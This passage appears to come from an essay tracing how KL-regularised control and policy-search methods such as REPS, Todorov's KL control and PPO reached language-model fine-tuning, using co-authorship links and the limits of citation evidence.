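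REPS is an odd choice for researchers who want to credit the earliest work rather than the work they built on, because Todorov had published a Gibbs policy with a non-uniform reference four years earlier. Researchers can also cite one work while using a method closer to another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar, for example, use what is essentially Todorov's recursion but cite REPS instead of him.

REPS has one earlier link to language models. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues mentioned it as an example of methods that, like the original Ψ-learning, keep each new policy close to the previous one. Their own reference policy is fixed, so REPS is a comparison and not the source of their penalty. The direct influence of REPS is clearer in reinforcement learning for control, where maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) returned to its formula.

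### People who worked on more than one strand

Author lists show that the research communities were less separate than their citations suggest. J. Andrew Bagnell co-wrote both the 2003 paper that REPS relies on and the 2008 paper on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Peters and colleagues cite the first but not the second. Marc Toussaint developed planning by EM with Storkey in 2006 and then co-wrote Rawlik's 2012 paper on Ψ-learning. Jaques and colleagues adapted Ψ-learning, so work on planning as inference did reach language models, even though the table's first column has a dash beside their names.

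Sergey Levine connects several of the later groups. He co-wrote the trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) paper, the advantage-weighted regression paper and the 2018 tutorial. Jaques and colleagues thank him, among others, for discussions of reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control. He also wrote a 2016 paper on Q-learning with Shixiang Gu, who co-wrote both of Jaques's papers.

John Schulman similarly links trust regions to language models, as first author of the TRPO and PPO papers and later a co-author of InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues took their version of PPO from OpenAI Baselines, a 2017 software collection whose authors include Schulman and Alec Radford. Radford is also one of Ziegler's co-authors.

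Korbak and his co-authors had links to work on both sides of their argument. Ethan Perez commented on Ziegler's paper before it was published. Christopher Buckley co-wrote a review of the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. Korbak wrote several papers with Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman, two of the researchers behind generative distributional control. These links may help explain why the paper treats the penalty as inference, though it cites Levine's tutorial as the source of that framework.

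Printed affiliations give less evidence of influence. Jaques's 2017 conference paper lists her at both Google Brain and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Gu at Google Brain, the University of Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. They held these posts simultaneously, so the listings don't show a move from one group to another. The REPS paper came from a different Max Planck institute, the one for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, so the shared name is no evidence of contact.

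### Why the strands stayed apart

Inconsistent naming was one obstacle to finding related work. Levine's tutorial lists four names for the connection between control and inference: Kalman duality in Todorov's work, maximum entropy reinforcement learning in Ziebart's, KL-divergence control in Kappen's and stochastic optimal control in Toussaint's. A search for one might easily miss the others. Levine considers the underlying framework and objective the same in all four, but this is a fair description only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

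The researchers were also working on different problems. Todorov wanted a control problem that was easy to solve, Ziebart wanted to explain observed behaviour, and Peters wanted a robot to learn from few attempts. Todorov's method assumes that the controller can freely choose the next state, so a roboticist with no model of the arm would have had little immediate use for it. That assumption suited Jaques's sequence models much better.

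Publication venues only partly explain who built on whom. The REPS paper and Ziebart's 2008 paper both appeared at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, two years apart. Todorov published his first paper on linearly solvable problems at Neural Information Processing Systems, the same conference series as Kakade's natural gradient and Kober and Peters's work on motor primitives, both of which the REPS paper cites. Jaques and colleagues cite both Kappen's 2012 article in the journal *Machine Learning* and Rawlik's paper at a robotics conference, even though those venues are further apart.

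### What reference lists cannot show

Earlier work can influence a paper that doesn't cite it, because researchers also learn from lectures, conversations and code, and may not cite ideas that everyone in their group already knows. Jaques's acknowledgement of Levine records one such conversation, but most go unrecorded. A cited paper may also have had no influence, since authors often add references after they have finished the work, sometimes at a reviewer's request.

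Simple citation counts can also mislead. Ziegler and colleagues cite "Peters et al., 2018", a paper on language-model pretraining that is unrelated to Jan Peters or policy search. A citation database that matched surnames alone would credit the wrong Peters. Jaques's conference paper has a stray question mark just before its citation of REPS, probably where another reference failed to print, and a database would miss that reference.

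Whether REPS built on KL control is the hardest case to settle. Todorov's work appeared early enough for Peters and colleagues to have known it, but they could have derived REPS without it. The published papers cannot settle the question, though drafts, letters or the researchers' own recollections might.
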